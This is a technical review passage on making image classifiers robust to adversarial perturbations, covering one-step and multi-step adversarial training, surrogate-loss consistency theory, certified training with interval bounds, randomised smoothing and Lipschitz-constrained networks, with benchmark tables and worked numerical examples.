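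| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

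Plain FGSM does better here than its collapse would suggest because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Early stopping is therefore a crude remedy for the collapse. The random start gives unreliable results on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs. Averaging the weights adds about six points to multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10, which removes most of the apparent advantage of the best one-step methods. Their remaining advantage is mainly speed. A run took about 2 hours with PGD, 1.05 hours with Pan's method and 0.7 to 0.8 hours with the strongest of the faster one-step methods.

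Pan's method adds two terms to the loss that keep the logits for clean and attacked images close together. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs with these terms alone still collapsed. Pan therefore added a guard that checks robust accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. With the 8-point threshold, one run recovered and finished at 50.61%. With a 10-point threshold, the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the same run finished at 7.94%.

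None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the guard collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the maximum step size during training. It compares the gradient at the random starting point with the gradient at the perturbed image, which training already computes for the weight update. If the loss is close to linear, the gradients agree and SORA allows steps of up to 2ε. If the gradients disagree, it shortens the steps for the next batch so that they don't skip the region where errors are forming. Each value in the image moves by a random amount up to the maximum step size. In one plain FGSM run, a similar measure of agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

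The advantage of adapting the step is clearest on unusual data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's lead over N-FGSM was much smaller, at 18.56% to 15.52%. Each method used one fixed configuration throughout. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found either none that worked on PathMNIST or ones that did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore need to be checked with a multi-step attack on each new dataset.

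### Can AI systems improve the procedure?

Lyu and colleagues included l_infinity adversarial training among the 140 research tasks in MLS-Bench. AI agents could rewrite the inner attack and the training loss, but not the network, the optimiser or the evaluation attacks. They received working code for ordinary training, PGD training and three later methods, including TRADES, which changes the loss. Each agent could do at most three test runs before submitting a method, which had to work on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

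The agents mostly recombined ideas from the code they had received. Qwen 3.6 Plus started from TRADES and gave more weight to images for which the network had little confidence in the true class under attack. Its method was the best of the five agents' submissions on both CIFAR datasets and the worst on MNIST. The expert reviewers called GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive, and it was the only one that used the margin explicitly. Its attack was designed to shrink the margin as well as raise the cross-entropy, and its training loss emphasised images with small margins.

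MLS-Bench scores each result on a scale where the worst human method supplied gets 0 and the best gets 50. Across eight tasks on trustworthy machine learning, including robust training, the best human methods averaged 45.6, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4, and the other four agents averaged between 26.2 and 33.5. All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so these scores may understate what current systems could do on the same task.

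## Which loss should stand in for counting errors?

The goal of robust training is to minimise errors under perturbation, but adversarial training replaces the error count with a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, in both the attack and the weight update. With three or more classes, cross-entropy works better for the update than for the attack.

### High loss without an error

As in the earlier example with logits, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error. Probabilities make the reason easier to see. Suppose an adversary can turn a cat image into either image A or image B:

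| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | cat (correct) |
| Image B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | dog (error) |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks image A, because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. With K classes, a prediction can be correct when that probability is barely above 1/K, which gives a loss of almost ln K. A prediction can be wrong only when that probability is at most 1/2, which gives a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. A loss between ln 2 and ln K can therefore come from a correct or an incorrect prediction. This range is empty with two classes, and its upper end is 1.10 with three classes, 2.30 with ten and 6.91 with 1,000.

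Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, conclude that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained classifiers. That is fair for attacks, since even one that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy can miss an error elsewhere in the l_p ball.

Training that makes the average worst-case cross-entropy small enough also guarantees a low robust risk. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so the robust risk is at most that average divided by 0.69. An average of 0.07, for example, guarantees a robust risk of at most about 10%. The average must use the true worst-case losses, which attacks tend to underestimate. Once it reaches 0.69, the bound is at least 100% and gives no information.

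### Attacking the margin instead

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker and the learner optimise different quantities. The attacker maximises the margin violation, which is the amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the true one:

maximise z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) over all δ in the ball and all wrong classes j

The learner still minimises cross-entropy, but at the perturbation this attacker finds. The game is "non-zero-sum" because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

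The perturbation with the highest margin violation causes an error if that violation is positive, and no perturbation in the ball causes one if it is negative. The attacker's problem is therefore exactly equivalent to finding an error. The learner's cross-entropy at the attacker's chosen point also gives a tighter bound on the robust risk than the highest cross-entropy in the ball, which it can't exceed. In the example, the bound is 0.80 instead of 0.92.

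The attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the training method BETA-AT. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Start a separate perturbation for each of the K − 1 wrong classes.
2. Raise z_j − z_y for each wrong class j with an ordinary gradient-based optimiser, returning to the ball and the valid pixel range after every step.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest final margin violation.
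4. Compute the cross-entropy there and update the weights.

Handling each class separately avoids the kinks that appear when the highest-scoring wrong class changes, but it multiplies the computation. With ten classes, a ten-step attack needs 90 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of 10, and with 1,000 classes it would need 9,990. The weight update also loses some of its justification. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed during the update when the perturbation maximises the same loss that the learner minimises, but with three or more classes the two losses differ.

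As an attack, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on each of nine leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. BETA used 30 steps, while AutoAttack used more and restarted several times. APGD-T, an existing 30-step attack that also targets classes one at a time, did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine networks. Targeting each class separately therefore seems to matter more than the choice of optimiser.

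BETA-AT mainly prevented a decline in robust accuracy late in training. Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with five l_infinity attacks of radius 8/255. At the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 44.32% for ten-step BETA-AT and 43.64% for ten-step PGD training. At the end of training, the figures were 44.12% and 39.45%.

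Robey and colleagues attribute the decline under PGD training to the mismatched surrogate. If that were the whole explanation, the decline should disappear with two classes, where both attackers have the same worst perturbations. Their experiments use ten classes, so they don't test this prediction.

### TRADES: separating two sources of error

An input adds to the robust risk if the network misclassifies it unperturbed, or if the network classifies it correctly but outputs a wrong class elsewhere in its ball. These cases can't overlap, so

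robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the ordinary error rate. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an adversary can push across a decision boundary. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) bases the training method TRADES on this split.

The proof covers two classes and a network with a single score s(x), whose sign gives the class. An ordinary surrogate loss controls the natural error. A boundary error occurs when the network classifies x correctly but gives some x′ in its ball the other label. The two scores then have opposite signs, or one is zero, so s(x)·s(x′) ≤ 0. If φ is a decreasing surrogate with φ(0) ≥ 1, then φ(s(x)·s(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. The boundary error is therefore at most the average, over the data, of the maximum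 of φ(s(x)·s(x′)/λ) over the ball. This bound depends on the network's outputs and not on the label, so developers can also train this part of the loss on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on two MNIST digits, 1 and 3, and called it tight because it exceeded the robust error by less than 0.007. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

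For K classes, TRADES minimises

cross-entropy of p(x) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where p(x) and p(x′) are the softmax probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over classes of p_k(x) · ln(p_k(x)/p_k(x′)), and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The weight β, which equals 1/λ, sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. PGD searches for x′ from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image itself.

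Zhang and colleagues describe the K-class version as a heuristic extension. Like cross-entropy, it can give a correct prediction a larger loss than an incorrect one. Suppose the clean probabilities are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with the true class first. Moving to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) gives a divergence of 0.55 and no error, while moving to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) gives 0.51 and an error.

### MART: more weight on hard images

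In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network and found that it misclassified 13% of the unperturbed training images. When they retrained it with those images left unperturbed, robust accuracy dropped sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed lowered it only slightly. Using a weaker attack on the misclassified images had little effect, but changing the loss on them had a larger one.

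Their method, MART, uses the loss

−ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − highest wrong p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here λ is a weight like β in TRADES. The first term is the cross-entropy of the perturbed image, and the second penalises the probability of the most probable wrong class for that image, which brings the margin into the learner's loss. The final factor gives more weight to images for which the network gives the true class a low probability even without an attack. MART still finds x′ by maximising cross-entropy.

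To compare the losses, take the cat image with clean probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Suppose every attack returns a perturbed image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, so the KL divergence is 0.193.

| Method | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | −ln 0.40 | 0.92 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.35 + 6 × 0.193 | 1.51 |
| MART, λ = 5 | 0.92 + 0.80 + 5 × 0.193 × 0.295 | 2.00 |

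If the network had given "cat" a clean probability of only 0.2, MART's last factor would be 0.8 instead of 0.295.

### Do the alternative losses help?

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Later comparisons found smaller differences. The next table gives results from two of them, using the checkpoints with the best robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a wide 34-layer network, and Robey and colleagues a smaller 18-layer one. The Carlini-Wagner attack optimises the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

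| Network and test | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART | BETA-AT, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, no attack | 87.30% | 84.22% | 84.17% | not tested |
| Wide, 20-step PGD | 52.68% | 56.40% | 58.56% | not tested |
| Wide, Carlini-Wagner | 50.73% | 51.98% | 54.58% | not tested |
| Small, no attack | 83.71% | 81.64% | 78.80% | 85.37% |
| Small, 40-step PGD | 45.91% | 47.76% | 48.41% | 45.22% |
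| Small, lowest of five attacks | 43.64% | 43.34% | 44.81% | 44.32% |

Plain adversarial training did much better in Wang and colleagues' comparison than in the original TRADES paper, partly because they chose the best checkpoint. At the end of training, plain adversarial training had 49.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD. On the wide network, TRADES's lead over plain adversarial training fell from 3.7 points under PGD to 1.3 under the margin attack. On the small network, the lead disappeared under the strongest attack. PGD on cross-entropy therefore seems to overstate TRADES's advantage.

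MART was more robust in both comparisons, but on the small network its lead was only about one point and its clean accuracy was five points lower. BETA-AT had the best clean accuracy and similar robustness, but took much more compute to train.

### Consistency, and why convex losses lack it

Experiments like these mix the effect of the loss with the effects of the network, the attack and the training schedule. Theorists isolate the loss by assuming that training can choose any classifier. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest possible value also has an error rate that approaches its lowest possible value. Adversarial consistency is the same property with the worst-case surrogate loss replacing the surrogate loss and the robust risk replacing the error rate.

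Calibration is the counterpart of consistency at a single input whose label may be random. In ordinary classification, the best score at each input doesn't depend on the scores elsewhere, so calibration and consistency are equivalent for the usual two-class losses. Under attack, the perturbation balls around different inputs can overlap, so one score may affect the worst-case loss of many inputs. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) explains that minimising the risk input by input then no longer works in general. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it may not be enough.

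The main results cover two classes and losses of the form φ(m), where m is the margin. For cross-entropy, φ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)). This function is convex, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. In ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as cross-entropy does. But *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that no convex loss is adversarially consistent.

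Suppose the data consist of a single ambiguous image, labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and the network outputs "cat" when its score is positive and "dog" otherwise. If the network gives the same answer throughout the l_p ball around the image, its robust error is 1/2, the lowest possible. If the score is instead slightly positive on one side of the image and slightly negative on the other, the adversary can always find a point in the ball that the network gets wrong, whichever label is correct, so the robust error is 1.

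| Scores in the ball | Worst-case cross-entropy | Worst-case ramp loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on one side, −0.1 on the other | 0.744 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 on one side, −0.01 on the other | 0.698 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 on one side, −0.001 on the other | 0.694 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.813 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

As the scores shrink, the cross-entropy approaches its minimum of 0.693, but the robust error stays at 1. Every convex loss has this problem, because when the labels are evenly split, the average loss is lowest at a score of zero, which is on the decision boundary.

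Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a similar counterexample in which both classes are spread evenly over the same region. They also prove that this is the only obstacle. For continuous, non-negative losses that never increase with the margin and fall to zero as it grows, a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

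the lowest value of ½φ(m) + ½φ(−m), over all m, is below φ(0)

In other words, committing to one class must give a lower average loss than a score of zero, even when both labels are equally likely. The ramp loss in the table, which is 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1 and stays there, meets this condition. The average of φ(1) and φ(−1) is 0.5, while φ(0) is 1.

A sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m − τ)), also qualifies if τ is positive. It doesn't qualify when τ = 0, because the average of the loss at m and −m is then 1/2 for every margin m. Meunier and colleagues had proved that shifted losses of this kind are calibrated and suspected that they were consistent.

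These losses are harder to train with. The ramp loss is flat for negative margins, so a misclassified image contributes no gradient.

Some earlier papers disagreed partly because several of them counted a score of exactly zero as an error for both classes. Meunier and colleagues object that this convention would make convex losses inconsistent even without an adversary, because on the ambiguous image a score of zero minimises the surrogate but always counts as wrong.

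### When convex losses still work

An inconsistent loss can still work for a particular data distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is adversarially consistent for that data distribution exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique.

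The optimal classifier is "essentially unique" if any two optimal classifiers differ only in ways that don't matter, meaning that every way of labelling the region where they disagree is also optimal. The ambiguous image fails this test because "always cat" and "always dog" are both optimal, but a mixture of them within the ball is not.

Frank applies the result to two equally likely classes on a line, both normally distributed with the same variance. The optimal robust classifier is unique if ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means at −1 and 1, convex losses therefore work for ε below 1 and fail for ε of 1 or more. If the means are equal and the variances differ, convex losses work for every ε. But Frank also cites a distribution for which they fail at every positive ε, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. No general method yet exists for checking uniqueness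 in more than one dimension.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds bounds on how quickly the robust error approaches its minimum. The bounds limit the excess robust error, the amount above that minimum, in terms of the excess surrogate risk.

- If the lowest robust risk is zero, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For cross-entropy this is a factor of 1.44.
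- For adversarially consistent losses, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk, whatever the distribution. For the ramp loss the constant can be 1.
- For cross-entropy on noisy data, a similar bound holds if one class is clearly more likely than the other at every point after an optimal attack. If the likelier class always has a probability of at least 75%, the constant is about 20. It grows without limit as that probability approaches 50%.
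- For other cases where the optimal classifier is unique, the bound depends on how much probability the attack leaves near an even split. In the example with two normal distributions, it gets weaker as ε approaches half the distance between the means.

The zero-risk case probably applies to CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, where balls around images of different classes don't seem to overlap. If so, inconsistency is unlikely to explain the errors of trained networks. These networks are also far from the minimum the theory assumes. A network with 50% robust accuracy has an average worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.35, while the lowest possible value would be close to zero.

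### Results for K classes

Some of this carries over directly to K classes. Cross-entropy remains inconsistent, since the ambiguous image could still be a cat or a dog when the dataset has many other classes. It still works when the lowest robust risk is zero, because a classifier that separates the balls can bring the worst-case cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its logits, while every error incurs a loss of at least 0.69.

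*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) goes further with a family of K-class losses that includes a modified cross-entropy:

max over x′ of ln(1 + sum over wrong classes k of r(z_y(x′) − z_k(x′)))

The function r is a ramp that falls from 1 at a lead of zero to 0 at a chosen lead ρ. Ordinary cross-entropy uses exp(−lead) instead, which grows without limit when a rival is ahead. The paper proves that, for suitable families of classifiers, including neural networks, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk, plus correction terms. These terms measure the gap between the best risk the family can achieve overall and the average of the best risks it can achieve at each input separately. They need not be zero when balls overlap, so the result is weaker than Frank and Niles-Weed's exact condition for two classes.

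Because the ramp makes this loss hard to optimise, the paper also derives a smoother upper bound for training. This bound adds an ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on how much an adversary can change the gaps between the true class's score and the other classes' scores. Like TRADES, it separates accuracy from stability, but it measures stability with logits instead of probabilities. The paper reports that the resulting algorithm significantly outperforms TRADES. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other common families of K-class losses, and stresses that a good bound is not enough if the chosen classifiers can't achieve a low surrogate risk.

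## Can training use a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss?

Whatever loss an attack reaches in the perturbation ball, the true maximum is at least as high. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. It uses a relaxation, a simplified set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball, and takes the worst loss in that set:

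loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from a relaxation

The upper bound can also prove robustness. If the true class has the highest score everywhere in the relaxed set, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a program called a verifier finds such a proof.

### Why exact verification is hard

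A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If a can take either sign within the ball, the unit is unstable, and an exact verifier has to check both signs. Once it fixes a sign for every unit, the logits are linear in the input and the true class's lowest lead over a rival class is easy to compute. But 50 unstable units can have up to 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of signs.

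No shortcut works for every network unless P = NP. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Guy Katz and others with proving this by linking verification to satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. One way to see the link is to build the formula into a network:

1. Give each variable one input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. An l_infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5 contains all the assignments.
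2. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", add a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)). With inputs of 0 or 1, this is zero exactly when the clause is true.
3. For each variable, add the penalty a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1.
4. Let the true class's lead be the sum of all these terms.

The lead reaches zero somewhere in the ball exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve satisfiability, which is NP-hard.

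Practical verifiers start with a relaxation and split unstable units into cases only where the relaxation fails to give a proof, but this can still take a very long time. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried to verify adversarially trained networks in five settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With 1,000 seconds per image, they could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images in any setting. The networks may well be robust on many of the images, but their training did nothing to make proofs easy to find.

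### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest relaxation in common use. It tracks a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, it converts each interval to a centre μ and a radius r and computes

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, it applies max(0, a) to both ends of the interval.

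For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and the classes cat, dog and fox. The input (0.6, 0.4) belongs to the class cat, and an l_infinity adversary can change each value by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Formula | Clean value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x_1 | | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Input x_2 | | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| a_1 | x_1 + x_2 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| a_2 | 2x_1 − 2x_2 − 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
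| h_1 | max(0, a_1) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h_2 | max(0, a_2) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Cat logit | 2h_1 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Dog logit | h_1 + h_2 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Fox logit | h_2 − h_1 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |

The lowest cat logit is below the highest dog logit, so these output intervals prove nothing. A better method subtracts the formulas before applying the intervals. The lead over "dog" is h_1 − h_2, which is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The lead over "fox" is 3h_1 − h_2, which is at least 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Both are positive, so the network labels the whole ball "cat". These worst-case logit differences enter the cross-entropy in place of the clean ones:

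IBP loss = ln(1 + exp(−0.2) + exp(−1.8)) = 0.69

The next table compares this with the exact worst case and with a tighter relaxation. The tighter relaxation replaces the constant upper bound of 0.6 on the unstable unit with a sloping line, h_2 ≤ 0.75(a_2 + 0.2).

| | Clean | Exact worst case | Sloping line | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over "dog" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lead over "fox" | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
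| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

A single gradient-sign step moves the input to (0.7, 0.3) and finds the maximum of 0.57, but the attack doesn't prove that this is the maximum. The intervals are loose because they treat h_1 and h_2 as independent. h_1 is lowest only when x_1 = 0.5 and h_2 is highest only when x_1 = 0.7, so the two can't occur together. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

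### Why loose intervals can train better

Networks trained with tight relaxations alone have consistently done worse than networks trained with intervals, although one would expect the sloping line to be better for training because it is almost exact here. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations.

Nikola Jovanović and others found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise. For example, some of these relaxations bound each ReLU from below with one of two lines, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

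Yuhao Mao and others showed that IBP training changes the network until the intervals fit it well. Suppose training replaced a_2 in the example with 1 − 2x_2. Its clean value would still be 0.2, and the exact worst lead over "dog" would still be 0.4. But the lowest h_1 and the highest h_2 would both occur at x_2 = 0.3, so the interval bound would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and become exact. A relaxation's looseness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its looseness after training.

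Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives tight bounds for few networks, and those networks fit the data less well. On CIFAR-10 at an l_infinity radius of 2/255, a network trained with IBP labelled 67.49% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.67% for an adversarially trained network of the same type. IBP training can also fail early if the intervals are wide, so developers raise the radius ε gradually from zero over many epochs.

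### Mixing attacks with intervals

Newer methods aim between the two bounds. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss found by PGD) + α · (IBP loss)

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.63. SABR instead propagates a smaller box around the adversarial point. Suppose the box is half as wide and centred on (0.65, 0.35) so that it stays inside the ball. The lead over "dog" is then at least 0.3, and the loss is 0.62. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

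None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound. A verifier provides the guarantee after training by checking the finished network image by image, so the training loss only has to produce networks it can verify.

### AD-CERT

Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT in June 2026. It replaces the attack loss with distillation, in which one network learns from another's output probabilities. They first train a teacher adversarially, then train a student of the same design on

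(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · (IBP loss of the student)

PGD attacks the student, which learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The interval bounds do not use the teacher.

This changes how large a margin the loss rewards. Cross-entropy always falls as the margin widens, whereas the distillation term is lowest when the student's logit gaps match the teacher's. If the teacher gives the cat class a probability of 0.8 and the other classes 0.1 each, the target gap between the cat logit and each of the others is ln 8, or about 2.08. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gives a smoother objective. However, the distillation term isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT no longer averages two true bounds.

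The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10 under l_infinity. CC-DIST also learns from a robust teacher, but matches its internal features instead of its output probabilities.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
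| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Under AutoAttack, the AD-CERT networks scored 68.39% at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255. Their true robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 65.08% and 68.39% at 2/255, and between 35.84% and 36.69% at 8/255. The teachers scored 72.41% and 41.99% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracies of 88.67% and 73.55%. At 8/255, making the network's robustness provable lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5.

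AD-CERT has a small lead over earlier methods, beating CC-DIST by 0.48 and 0.32 points. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise because results varied by about that much between training runs. When Melis and colleagues retrained both methods with the same teacher, the gap at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points, mainly because CC-DIST fell to 59.80%, well below its published result. They accept that better tuning might narrow the gap.

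Results depend heavily on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the settings of four older methods and improved most of the published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear bounds, from 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy, ahead of AD-CERT's 28.19%.

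Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose these settings by their results on the test images. Choosing them on held-out training images instead almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10, so published figures probably overstate how well the methods work on new data.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since IBP, which reached 35.35% after retuning. Only SortNet has done much better, at 40.39%. It isn't a ReLU network, and its guarantee comes from a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change.

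### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers scale poorly to large networks because they have to propagate bounds through every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and outputs the class predicted most often. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network.

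Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. If the network predicts the top class with probability p > 1/2 under the noise, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer within the l_2 radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

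The proof finds the worst network that is consistent with p. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise by δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, shows which network loses the most votes for the top class. It is one that predicts that class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and another class on the far side. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, because the top class has probability p there. Moving the noise towards the boundary reduces that probability to

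Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖_2/σ)

This share of the votes stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖_2 is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p keeps at least as large a share. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adapts a second proof, by Hadi Salman and others, based on Lipschitz continuity.

With more than two classes, the formula can waste information, because it assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one rival. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use a version with the probabilities p_1 and p_2 of the two most likely classes:

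R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_1) − Φ⁻¹(p_2))

For σ = 0.5, p_1 = 0.6 and p_2 = 0.1, this gives 0.38, while the simpler formula gives 0.13.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so developers estimate a lower bound from samples. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 14 seconds on a single graphics card. Even if all 10,000 predictions agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is therefore about 0.80. More noise raises this cap but hides more of the image. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced clean accuracy from 86.61% to 47.98%.

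Sun and colleagues therefore let a second smoothed classifier choose σ for each image, and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This beat the previous method with adjustable noise at most radii, but on ImageNet a fixed σ of 0.5 still did better at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs no sampling. If moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of logits by at most L·d in l_2, the prediction can't change within

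R = (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 appears because a perturbation can lower one logit and raise the other at the same time. Brau and colleagues give the same result for other norms, with 2 in place of √2 under l_infinity. The certificate can be computed from the two logits, so it requires only one ordinary forward pass.

Multiplying the layers' constants, as Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues did, usually gives a value of L too high to be useful. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, and so does their product. There are three main ways to get such matrices:

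- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but doesn't guarantee it.
- A formula turns any matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one. The exponential of θ − θᵀ, for example, is always orthogonal.
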